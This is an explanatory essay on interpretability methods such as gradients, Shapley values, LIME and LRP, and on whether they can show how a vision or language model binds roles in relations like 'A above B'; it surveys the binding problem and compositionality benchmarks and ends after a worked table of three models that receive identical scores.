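# Whether saliency and attribution methods can capture relational and compositional content in model reasoning

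## What do attribution methods compute, and what is relational content?

An attribution method explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. The parts can be pixels, patches of an image, or words. Plotted over the input, the scores form a heatmap, also called a saliency map. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual color scheme, in which red marks parts that raise the output and blue marks parts that suppress it. People use the scores to check what a model based a prediction on. In an example from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a model predicts that a patient has flu. The doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted toward the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted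 against it, and can then decide whether to trust it.

Sneezing is evidence of flu more or less on its own, but other judgments depend on how things are related. For example, two pictures might show the same two shapes, with A above B in one and B above A in the other. A vision model asked "Is A above B?" correctly answers yes for the first and no for the second. The model relied on A and B both times, so an explanation of the difference has to convey which shape it treated as the upper one. Whether one score per part can convey this depends on what attribution methods calculate and on what a relation adds to the things it relates.

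### Scores from gradients

Write the model as a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns one number, such as its score for the answer "yes". An attribution is then a list of n numbers φ₁, …, φₙ. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it relative to a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of everything that matters. For an image model they suggest a black image, and for a text model a vector of zeros in place of each word. Their reasoning is that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. Completeness is the property that the scores account for the whole of that comparison:

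φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a more general version that replaces f(x′) with the average output over a distribution of baseline inputs.

The simplest function for which the methods give different attributions is a product of two features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), uses it as the running example. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. The output drops to 0 if either feature does, so the model behaves like a rule that needs both features.

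Gradient times input multiplies each feature by the slope of the output with respect to it:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) read this as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the feature were set to zero. For a linear model the estimate is exact. Ancona and colleagues give the example of two investments that produce final capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. With $100,000 in x₁ and $1,000 in x₂, the scores are $105,000 and $10,000, which sum to the final $115,000. The slopes alone, 1.05 and 10, rank the investments in the opposite order because they measure how much each additional dollar would return. For the product x₁x₂, each feature has slope 1 at (1, 1), so each scores 1. The scores sum to 2 although the output rose only from 0 to 1, so completeness fails.

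Slopes can also vanish where a feature mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. As x goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it flattens out at x = 1, so the slope at x = 2 is zero and so is the score. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

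φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. For the product with baseline (0, 0), the path runs through the points (α, α). The slope for each feature at each point is α, which averages ½, so each feature scores ½. With baseline (1, 0), however, only x₂ changes along the path, and the scores become 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Sarpong and Commey stress that neither result is an error. The scores from (0, 0) measure how credit divides when both features arrive together, while those from (1, 0) measure what x₂ added once x₁ was already there.

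### Scores from removing parts

A removal test runs the model with some parts of the input deleted or masked. The most direct version, leave-one-out, scores a part by the drop in output when that part alone goes missing. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, average over many such tests. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the parts in the set S are present. Then

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

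where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out part i. In words: add the parts one at a time in every possible order, note how much the output changes when part i arrives, and take the average. For the product, if x₁ arrives first it changes nothing and x₂ then brings the whole output of 1. In the opposite order x₁ brings it. Each feature scores ½.

The agreement with Integrated Gradients is partly coincidental. For the minimum of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues compute scores of 1 and 0 under Integrated Gradients, because the smaller number sets the output all along the path from baseline to input. The Shapley values are ½ and ½, because the minimum stays at zero until both numbers have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

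Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their SHAP method on Shapley values and made explicit a form that many attribution methods share. Each one replaces the model with a simple stand-in,

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is absent. They proved that within this form only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together: the stand-in matches the model on the actual input, missing parts score zero, and a part's score never falls when the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before. The theorem leaves open what "absent" means. SHAP fills the gap with an average over values the missing part could plausibly have taken, other versions insert a baseline value, and the scores can differ. Exact calculation is also expensive, with 2ⁿ combinations to run, so software samples them.

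LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits the stand-in by regression. It masks random subsets of the input, records the model's output for each, and chooses the linear function g that minimizes

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here π(z) gives more weight to masked inputs that stay close to the original, and Ω(g) keeps the explanation short, for instance by capping the number of words. For text, LIME uses a bag of words, recording only whether each word is present. For images, it uses super-pixels, contiguous patches of similar color, which it grays out. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that these representations limit what LIME can explain. In their example, a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which the presence or absence of patches can't explain.

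For the product, the best linear fit over all four combinations of present and absent features, weighted equally and without the penalty, is −¼ + ½z₁ + ½z₂. It misses the true output by ¼ at all four points. Leave-one-out has the same problem. Removing x₁, x₂, or both lowers the output by 1 in each case, so no two scores can match each single removal and also add up to the effect of removing both features. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that, for leave-one-out and the gradient-based methods they compared, summed scores match the effect of removing every possible subset of parts only if the model behaves linearly. Otherwise, one number per part is not enough to record how parts interact, so each method matches some removals and not others.

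### Scores from passing relevance backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works back through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set the relevance of the output neuron equal to the output itself and hand it down, layer by layer, under a conservation rule: the relevances in every layer must sum to the same total. The input scores therefore add up to f(x). A common way to divide the relevance Rⱼ of a neuron among its inputs is in proportion to what each input fed into it:

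Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ) · Rⱼ

where a is an activation and w a connection weight. Suppose a neuron receives 2 with weight 3 and 1 with weight −1, and so outputs 6 − 1 = 5. Its relevance of 5 divides into 6 and −1. Relevance then passes through activation functions unchanged, a step that *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes some early transformer versions left out. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that in networks built from piecewise linear functions such as ReLU, with bias terms included in the sums, this rule gives the same scores as gradient times input.

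Conservation alone does not determine the scores, as Bach and colleagues note. Splitting the same 5 in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution would give about 4.3 and 0.7. These scores also sum to 5, but they hide the fact that one input lowered the output.

LRP needs a separate rule for products, and a recent one for transformers splits relevance equally between the two factors, so each factor of x₁x₂ gets ½ at (1, 1). With three factors, the scores depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The scores are 6, 6 and 12 when the product is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, and 12, 6 and 6 when it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4). Leave-one-out gives every factor 24 in either order. Sarpong and Commey list LRP's standard rules as implementation-invariant, meaning that two networks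 that compute the same function get the same scores, but this example refutes that for the product rule. This matters for relations because two LRP maps may differ only in how the networks arrange their arithmetic, even when the networks respond to the same things.

### Relations, roles and fillers

A relation is a fact about two or more entities taken together, such as A being above B. Each relation has roles that entities can fill. "Above" has an upper and a lower role, and "bit" has a biter and a bitten. The entity in a role is its filler, and the link between the two is a binding. How a system, whether brain or machine, keeps track of its bindings is an old problem.

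A role swap exchanges the fillers of two roles without changing the set of entities. For example, swapping the roles in "the dog bit the man" gives "the man bit the dog", which uses the same words to describe a different event. No removal test performs a role swap, because masking the dog removes it from the sentence instead of making it the victim. Swaps are informative only for relations with a direction, since "A is next to B" means the same thing after the swap.

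Relations also hold between the parts of a single object. *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) discusses a classifier that separates teapots from vases. Images of both can contain a handle, a spout-like shape and painted flowers, so the classifier may need to check whether the spout is to the right of the handle. This relation holds only for teapots that face right, so the paper treats it as a rule for a cluster of images, not for all teapots. The paper argues that heatmaps are enough when the presence of simple features determines the class, but not when spatial arrangement does.

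Relational content is one kind of compositional content, which is information about how the parts of an input combine to determine the meaning of the whole. "Not bad" is a simple example of compositional content that doesn't involve a relation between two entities. Suppose a sentiment model outputs −1 for "bad", 0 for "not", 0 for an empty text, and +1 for "not bad". The Shapley value of "not" is 1, the average of its effect when added first (0) and when added after "bad" (2). The Shapley value of "bad" is 0, the average of −1 and 1. The scores are complete, but "bad" gets the same score as a word the model ignores, even though deleting it would lower the output from 1 to 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond toy models. Their result covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is linear if, when a model simply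 adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends only on its own effect. For these methods, a score of zero does not in general imply that the output is insensitive to the feature, and a positive score does not in general imply that increasing the feature would raise the output.

A model's output can depend jointly on two features without capturing a relation between them. The product x₁x₂ depends on both features but is symmetric in them, so a model of that form could detect that A and B are both present without distinguishing which is on top.

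### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

Most current language models and many vision models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and small patches in an image, and turns each token into a vector. Attention layers then move information between tokens. As Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues set out in *Revisiting LRP* (2025), a layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much the one draws on the other, and each token receives a weighted mix of values:

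Attention(X) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q, K and V are matrices that stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d is the length of a key. The softmax turns each token's query-key scores into weights that sum to one.

This formula doesn't depend on word order. If the tokens were shuffled, each one would receive the same mix as before, so the two sentences about the dog and the man would produce the same result. Transformers therefore need a positional encoding, a signal that marks where each token is. Some models add a position vector to each token's vector at the input. Others, such as LLaMA, rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with position, which makes their match depend on the distance between the tokens. A text model thus relies on position as well as the words themselves to represent who bit whom.

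Each layer adds its output to the vector it received. The running sum at a token position is called the residual stream. By the later layers, the stream at "dog" can hold information that attention moved there from "bit" and "man", so a score for the input word "dog" is not a score for the content stored at its position.

LRP also needs a rule for dividing relevance in attention, which multiplies queries by keys and weights by values. The equal-split rule sends relevance to all of them. An older variant treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. You et al. found that the older variant agreed better with leave-one-out on BERT, a language model they tuned to judge the sentiment of reviews. But this variant gives no relevance to the queries and keys, through which one token picks out another. A method can therefore match the effects of deleting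 words more closely while leaving out the step in which the model connects them.

Probes and activation patching examine a model's internal activations instead of scoring its input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as which object is the upper one, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another, for instance from a run on a picture with A on top into a run on a picture with B on top. If the answer flips, the copied activations helped cause the change.

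### Three questions about a heatmap

Arguments over whether heatmaps capture relations often run three questions together.

- Does the map change under a role swap? To find out, compute the map for both pictures and compare. A change is weak evidence, because when shape A moves from the top of the picture to the bottom, any heat on A moves with it, whatever the model computed.

- Can a reader tell the relation from the map? This is a question about people as well as about scores. A reader who sees the heatmap drawn over the picture can take the relation from the picture, so a fair test has to separate what the scores add from what was visible anyway.

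- Does the map show that the model used the relation? A model might answer "yes" because it compared two heights, because it found both shapes and stopped there, or because A usually came out on top in its training data. Strong scores on both shapes are compatible with all three.

The last question is the hardest to answer from attribution scores alone. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for reasonably rich models, a user with only the output of a complete and linear method cannot in general do better than random guessing at predicting how the model responds to changes in a feature near the given input. Their theorem covers single features, not relations, and stronger assumptions about the model can restore some reliability. They recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly. For the two shapes, the obvious query is the picture with A and B swapped.

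## What is the binding problem?

The binding problem is the problem of keeping track of which properties and roles belong to which objects. A system can detect "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" in a picture without recording whether the square or the circle is red. In the notation of *Beyond Correct Answers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a claim about a picture has numbered positions, and a binding b assigns an object in the picture to each position. "A above B" becomes above(b(1), b(2)), with b(1) = A and b(2) = B. A role swap exchanges the two values of b.

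### Apples, letters and lovers

In the 1980s the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg described a problem for theories of the brain called the "superposition catastrophe". Suppose some neurons signal colors and others signal shapes. A red apple on its own activates "red" and "apple", which is unambiguous. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates what happens when a green pear is added. Now "red", "apple", "green" and "pear" are all active, and the same four would be active for a green apple and a red pear. The paper credits Frank Rosenblatt, who invented an early neural network called the perceptron, with pointing out a simple form of the problem in 1961.

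A separate unit for every combination would remove the ambiguity, but the number of units would grow quickly. Ten colors and ten shapes would need 100 units instead of 20, and ordered pairs of the resulting objects would need 10,000. Greff and colleagues also object that if the features for a red apple have nothing in common with those for a green one, a network can't easily compare the two or apply what it has learned about one to the other.

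People make binding errors too. In 1982 the psychologists Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt flashed rows of colored letters at volunteers, whose main task was to report the digits at either end. The volunteers often reported a letter from the row in the color of a different letter. Treisman called these errors illusory conjunctions. She proposed that the visual system registers colors and shapes separately and needs attention to join them, so when attention is elsewhere, it still registers the features but pairs them incorrectly.

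Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn moved the problem from perception to thought in a 1988 critique of neural networks. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity and argued that it needs an explanation. If thoughts are built like sentences, the explanation is easy, because both thoughts use the same parts in the same structure. A network with one node each for John, loving and Mary activates the same three nodes for both. Separate nodes for "John as subject" and "Mary as object" can distinguish the two thoughts, but they are not enough when the network represents more than one thought at once. If John loves Mary while Bill hates Sally, the active nodes don't show which man loves and which hates. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that one could wire or train a network to handle both sentences, but they objected that nothing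 about networks as such guaranteed that a network able to handle one could handle the other.

### Sums and tensor products

The superposition problem is easy to reproduce with vectors. Give each concept its own direction:

red = (1, 0, 0, 0), blue = (0, 1, 0, 0), square = (0, 0, 1, 0), circle = (0, 0, 0, 1)

If a scene's vector is the sum of its concepts' vectors, with one coordinate each for red, blue, square and circle, then a red square with a blue circle gives (1, 1, 1, 1), and so does a blue square with a red circle. Choosing other vectors for the concepts doesn't help, because the order of addition doesn't change the sum. The sum can show which colors and shapes are present, but not which color belongs to which shape.

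Paul Smolensky's tensor products, which he published in 1990, were a direct answer to this. He gave the roles vectors of their own and multiplied each filler by its role before adding:

T = Σ rᵢ ⊗ fᵢ

The symbol ⊗ is the outer product, which multiplies every component of the role vector r by every component of the filler vector f and arranges the results in a grid. For a case in two dimensions, let the fillers be A = (1, 2) and B = (3, 1), and let the roles be upper = (1, 1) and lower = (1, −1). The plain sum A + B is (4, 3) whichever shape is on top. The tensor products are:

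| Scene | First row of T | Second row of T |
|---|---|---|
| A above B | A + B = (4, 3) | A − B = (−2, 1) |
| B above A | B + A = (4, 3) | B − A = (2, −1) |

The first row is the bag of concepts again, identical in both scenes. The second row changes sign under the swap, so the whole grid distinguishes them. We can also recover the fillers from the grid. To find what is on top, we weight the rows by the upper role, (1, 1), and add them. For the first scene this gives (4, 3) + (−2, 1) = (2, 4), which is twice A. For the second it gives (6, 2), which is twice B. Dividing by 2, the squared length of the role vector, gives the filler exactly.

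This works because the two role vectors point in different directions. If both were (1, 1), each row would be A + B, and swapping the shapes would again leave the grid unchanged. With the simplest choice, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the grid stores the upper shape in its first row and the lower shape in its second. The drawback is size, since a role vector of length m and a filler vector of length n need a grid of m × n numbers.

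Smolensky's products pair each filler with a role, whereas the symmetric product x₁x₂ multiplies two fillers with each other. A system that represents relations therefore needs some interaction between what a thing is and what place it occupies, not just any interaction.

### Segregation, representation and composition

Greff and colleagues combined these strands into a single framework that breaks the binding problem into three parts. Segregation is dividing raw input into entities, for instance deciding which pixels make up the pear. Representation is keeping each entity's features together and separate from those of other entities. Composition is using the entities in relations and inferences, including ones that did not appear in training.

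According to the survey, a representation must keep information about different objects separate, even for new combinations of features. It must also use a common format for all objects, so that a relation like "bigger than" can apply to any of them. The survey groups existing techniques by how they keep objects separate. Some give each object its own slot, a reserved part of the network's memory. Others tag features that belong together, for example by having the neurons for "red" and "apple" fire in synchrony. Still others use tensor products, which reduce to slots when the role vectors are as simple as (1, 0) and (0, 1).

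Slots also have weaknesses. A network that assigns slots by location can bind a color to a shape because both are in the same place, but when an object moves, it changes slots, which makes its identity hard to follow. A network that assigns slots by category can't hold two objects of the same category.

Greff and colleagues argued that the binding problem is the underlying reason neural networks generalize less well than people, and that networks don't learn to process symbols simply as a byproduct of training. They wanted designers to build in mechanisms that would help. Transformers already had one, self-attention, which the survey counts among the slot-based methods. Language models have also been found to learn their own tags, called binding IDs. Experiments on trained models show that the survey's diagnosis has held up less well than its vocabulary.

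### The swapped-caption tests of 2022

Attribution can't reveal a relation that the model doesn't use. If a model gives the same answer to "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", a heatmap that doesn't distinguish them may be accurate. We therefore need to know whether models themselves confuse swapped roles. In 2022, two groups tested this on models that match images with captions.

The best known of those models is OpenAI's CLIP. It has two separate encoders, one that turns an image into a single vector and one that does the same for a caption. The matching score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Training raises the score of true pairs and lowers that of all other pairings in a batch. Models of this design, called dual encoders, have to pack a whole scene into one vector, so they are a natural place to look for superposition.

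In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) introduced a benchmark called ARO, for attribution, relation and order. ("Attribution" here means assigning properties to objects, not explaining outputs.) From annotated photographs they made 23,937 relation tests, each with one image and two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Another 28,748 tests swapped attributes. In one of them, the correct caption described a cat as crouched and a door as open, and the wrong caption exchanged the two adjectives. Guessing would score 50% on both kinds of test. CLIP averaged 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs. Another model, BLIP, averaged 66% and 56%, and assigned a probability of 81% to "the grass is eating the horse". On attributes, BLIP scored 88% and CLIP 62%. A third model, Flava,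 scored 25% on relations. Ignoring word order can't explain that result, because a model that ignored it would score near 50%.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also proposed a cause. A batch of training data rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so a model can do well in training by treating each caption as a bag of concepts. When they shuffled the words of the captions in two standard image-search benchmarks, most models lost little accuracy. When they trained CLIP further with swapped captions as wrong answers, its relation score rose from 63% to 81% and its attribute score from 62% to 71%.

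However, a model could answer some ARO examples without looking at the image. It could reject the caption about grass eating a horse, for instance, because grass doesn't eat horses. *Winoground*, a smaller benchmark from the same year, prevents this by adding a second image. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) had four experts write 400 pairs of captions with identical words and find a photograph for each caption. One pair, for example, puts a tree in a shopping cart in the first caption and the cart in the tree in the second. The text score counts an example as correct if both images score higher with their own caption than with the other. The image score requires both captions to score higher with their own image. The group score requires both conditions.

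| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Random scores | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| VinVL | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| FLAVA (matching version) | 32.3 | 20.5 | 14.3 |
| CLIP | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| VisualBERT | 15.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

No model scored above chance on the group measure. Thrush and colleagues also included an early heatmap of a binding failure, showing how strongly the model ViLT aligned each image region with the words of the caption. The heatmap highlighted a brown dog as strongly for "white dog" as for "brown dog". ViLT's group score was 9.25, so it is more likely that the model made little use of the adjective than that the heatmap failed to show its effect.

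Low group scores need careful reading, however. Suppose a model gives the first image 0.30 with its own caption and 0.29 with the other, and gives the second image 0.25 with its own caption and 0.24 with the other. Both images favor the right caption. But the second caption scores 0.29 with the wrong image and 0.25 with the right one, so the example fails, merely because the first image scores higher with everything. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, proposed comparing the two complete pairings instead, which for two images and two captions means checking whether

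s₁₁ + s₂₂ > s₁₂ + s₂₁

where sᵢⱼ is the score of image i with caption j. The example passes, with 0.55 against 0.53. By this measure SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, rises from 10.25 to 67 on Winoground, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, rises from 69.75 to 91.38.

Part of the increase comes from an easier test. Random scores now pass half the time instead of one time in six, so SigLIP's 67 is a modest result. GPT-4.1's 91.38 also isn't directly comparable with the human 85.5, because Thrush and colleagues showed people one image and one caption at a time and applied the stricter rule. Even so, GPT-4.1's uncorrected score was already far above that of any model from 2022.

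*Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) approaches the same problem by removing the content that the two captions share. For the captions "people fall on the leaves" and "the leaves fall on people", the model originally chose the right caption for each image but not the right image for each caption. After the removal, it got both right. Subtracting the average of the two caption vectors from each one leaves two exactly opposite vectors. If each image scores higher with its own caption, it now scores positively with that caption and negatively with the other, so each caption also scores higher with its own image. The original scores already contained the role information, but a larger signal about people and leaves masked it. The method doesn't always work, as with a dog on a couch and a person on the floor, where both images still scored higher with the same caption.

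### Where CLIP loses the binding

CLIP might fail these tests because its encoders never record which attribute goes with which object, or because the image and text encoders record it in ways that don't match. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, distinguished between these two explanations. They first confirmed the failure on computer-generated scenes with two objects. CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colors swapped 56% of the time for scenes of simple shapes and 50% of the time for scenes of animals.

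Then they trained probes on each encoder separately. For example, a probe for "cube" had to pick the cube's color from eight options using only the image vector. The test scenes contained only pairings missing from the training scenes. On the simple shapes, the probes were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for captions. A probe on the image vectors could also do a version of a search task from the psychology of attention, telling whether a red sphere was present among green spheres and red cubes. Its accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's own matching of images to captions stayed at chance.

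High probe scores alone would be weak evidence that CLIP's encoders bind attributes to objects. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to register attributes without linking them to objects, and probes still reached 66% on the image vectors and 85% on the caption vectors. Probes on CLIP's own vectors score much higher for images and somewhat higher for text. Stronger evidence comes from applying a single matrix to the caption vectors before comparing them with the image vectors. With the encoders frozen, this raised matching accuracy on the simple shapes from 58% to 95%. A matrix trained on ordinary captioned photographs raised CLIP's accuracy on ARO's relation tests from 63% to 82%. Both encoders contained the bindings, but in formats that cosine similarity alone could not match.

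Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* that CLIP's vector for a scene with two objects is roughly the sum of one vector for each object. This is also a superposition, but of whole objects, so a sum that contains a "red square" vector differs from one that contains a "blue square" vector. When they subtracted the parts of the image vectors that individual colors and shapes could account for, the accuracy of probes for the separate concepts fell from 94% to 5%, while the accuracy of probes for the combined objects fell only from 96% to 85%. Subtracting the object vectors reduced both to almost nothing.

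CLIP lacks a regular way of making an object vector from its concepts. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from a list of colors and shapes, then tested them on held-out objects. The predicted image vectors identified the right objects less than 20% of the time, though they usually identified the individual concepts correctly. CLIP seems to have learned its combinations more or less one by one, so there is little reason to expect its image and text vectors for a new combination to match. This is compatible with the successful probes, because reading a color out of an existing vector is easier than predicting the whole vector.

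They also trained dual encoders from scratch on artificial scenes. With 125,000 possible objects, the models' accuracy at recognizing unseen objects jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects in the training data rose from 30% to 40%. Sums of concept vectors could not reproduce these models' scene vectors well enough to identify objects, but formulas that also multiplied concept vectors could. Across about 500 models, those that generalized best were also those that the multiplicative formula fitted best. The models had learned something similar to Smolensky's solution without being designed to. This is evidence against Greff and colleagues' doubt that ordinary training would produce such structure. It also partly answers Fodor and Pylyshyn, since systematic binding emerged from training, but only when the data covered enough combinations.

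### Role assignment in newer models

In *CompoSET*, a benchmark from late 2026, Delisle and Perona objected that the paired images in earlier tests differ in scene, layout and style as well as in the relation, with about 97% of pixels changing. They generated 1,776 pairs in which a single edit changes about 8% of pixels, and scored 22 dual encoders with Winoground's group measure. The best model scored 13.9%, below the 16.7% expected from random scores. Scores ranged from 17% to 52% when the edit gave one object a new color, but 21 of the 22 models scored at most 5.8% when it swapped the colors of two objects.

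The scores don't establish Delisle and Perona's conclusion that the encoders systematically favor the wrong assignment. If one of two nearly identical images matches both captions slightly better, the group score is zero even when the model has no preference about the colors. The comparison between changed and exchanged colors is better evidence, and it supports the bag-of-concepts account. Some models that generate text did better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 42.5% on a sample of 200 pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 12% and 13%. None of the three is among the strongest models today.

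*ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) tested whether models can tell who does what to whom. In each of its 192 generated images, a man in red or a man in blue does one of 12 things to the other, such as pushing, feeding or carrying him. Sentences in German, Turkish, Japanese, English, Korean and Bangla describe the action. Half of them name the person acted on first, so a model that assumes the first person mentioned is the one acting gets those sentences wrong. Each model had to say who was acting in the image, who was acting in the sentence, and whether the two matched.

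The strongest of the eight main models, Qwen3-VL-32B, was nearly perfect throughout. Others failed at different stages. MiniCPM-V-4.5 interpreted the images without error, except for chasing scenes that are ambiguous in a still picture. But it identified the actor in only 16% of the German sentences that named the other person first, and answered only 7% of the matching questions correctly. It apparently relied on word order. In Japanese, InternVL3.5-8B correctly interpreted 99% of the images and 100% of the sentences that named the other person first, but it answered only 54.5% of the matching questions correctly, a gap of 44.9 points.

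Much of that gap came from a bias toward "yes", although it looks like a failure to combine two roles that the model had already worked out. InternVL3.5-8B accepted 99% of the true matches and 90% of the false ones. Its accuracy rose to 88% when Abtahi and Maksud moved the threshold between yes and no to a value set using other actions. As with the people and the leaves, the scores contained information about roles that didn't show in the answers. Asking the models to identify both actors before answering didn't reliably help, and often made them worse.

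Ma and colleagues found a sign of role sensitivity in a model's mistakes. They asked questions about left and right and added a written hint, telling the model to answer the question even if the hint was inaccurate. One version of the hint kept the question's roles and the other swapped them, so both contained the same words. For Qwen3, accuracy was about the same with the role-preserving hint as with no hint, but the swapped hint lowered it by 5.7 percentage points on one set of images and 10.6 on another. A model that treated text as a bag of words would have responded to both hints alike. The effect also depended on the order of the hint's parts. For GPT-4.1-mini, there was no loss on the first set, and the loss on the second was too small to distinguish from zero.

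## Can a heatmap in principle tell "A above B" from "B above A"?

At least some models distinguish "A above B" from "B above A", but several researchers have argued that heatmaps can't convey this distinction. They are right that scores for A and B don't show whether a model used the relation between them. The stronger claim, that the two arrangements receive the same explanation, is true only in some cases.

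### Blocks and triangles

*Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (Rabold, Deininger and colleagues, 2019) makes the argument with toy blocks. If a heatmap highlights a green block and a blue block, a viewer can't tell whether the classifier only needed both to be present or needed the green one to be on the blue one. The paper also gives the example of three windows, which suggest a house when side by side and a tower when stacked. Highlighting the windows doesn't explain why the classifier chose house or tower.

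Rabold and colleagues think highlighting leaves out more than relations. Highlighting an eye doesn't show whether it mattered that the eye was wide open. Absence is also hard to highlight. If a classifier labels a man as not a terrorist because he is holding a flower and not a weapon, the picture has no weapon to highlight. Their method, LIME-Aleph, swaps patches of the image instead of graying them out, and expresses the result as a logical rule.

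Tomaszewska and Biecek (2024), in *Position*, put the argument more generally. They imagine a network that correctly assigns two pictures to different classes. Both pictures show the same two triangles, but the angle between the triangles differs. Common heatmap methods would highlight the two triangles both times. Naming the highlighted regions wouldn't help, because both explanations would be "two triangles". Tomaszewska and Biecek want explanations to move from "where" to "how", and they compare spatial relations to interaction terms in statistics, which describe the joint contribution of two variables. Their practical examples include a train at a tunnel, where the order of engine, carriage and tunnel determines whether the train is entering or leaving.

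Tomaszewska and Biecek also tried five methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, on a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The networks estimated either the distance to the nearest vehicle in photographs taken from a car or the orientation of a simple shape. LIME highlighted the nearest vehicle, but they point out that a classifier that tells cars from planes could produce the same map. These trials are weaker evidence than the triangles because they consist of a few maps judged by eye, and neither task involves a relation between two objects in the picture.

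Haldekar, Ganesan and Oates (2017), in *Identifying Spatial Relations in Images using Convolutional Neural Networks*, had instead concluded from similar maps that heatmaps reveal how the network learned the relation. They slid a cover across each picture and recorded how much the network's error changed. For a ball behind a lamp, the map highlighted the ball and a spot between the two objects. For "above", the network sometimes responded to the gap between the objects. Tomaszewska and Biecek reply that without the captions it would be hard to tell which relation each map is supposed to show.

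Heat in the gap between the objects is still an interesting finding, because the triangle argument assumes that only the objects light up. Such heat suggests that the network responded to the objects' arrangement and not just to the objects themselves. But it doesn't show which object the network treated as the upper one, since the gap is there in either order. *CREG* (2026), a study of current models that answer questions about images, raises a related doubt about whether attribution follows the relation in the question or mainly reflects the layout of the picture.

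### Three models with the same scores

A small example makes the argument exact. Take a picture with shape A in the upper half and shape B in the lower half, and suppose that masking a shape removes it completely. Three models look at the picture:

- Model R outputs 1 if A is above B, and 0 otherwise.
- Model C outputs 1 if both shapes are present anywhere, and 0 otherwise.
- Model P adds ½ if A is in the upper half and ½ if B is in the lower half.

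Only R compares the positions of the two shapes. The table gives each model's output for every combination of masked and unmasked shapes, the resulting Shapley values, and the output after a role swap.

| Model | Nothing | A alone | B alone | A above B | Shapley values of A and B | B above A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 |
| P | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ and ½ | 0 |

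On these four runs, R and C behave like the product x₁x₂, so each shape scores ½. In P, each shape adds ½ no matter when it is added, so it also scores ½. The scores are complete for all three models, and someone who sees only the scores can't tell them apart.

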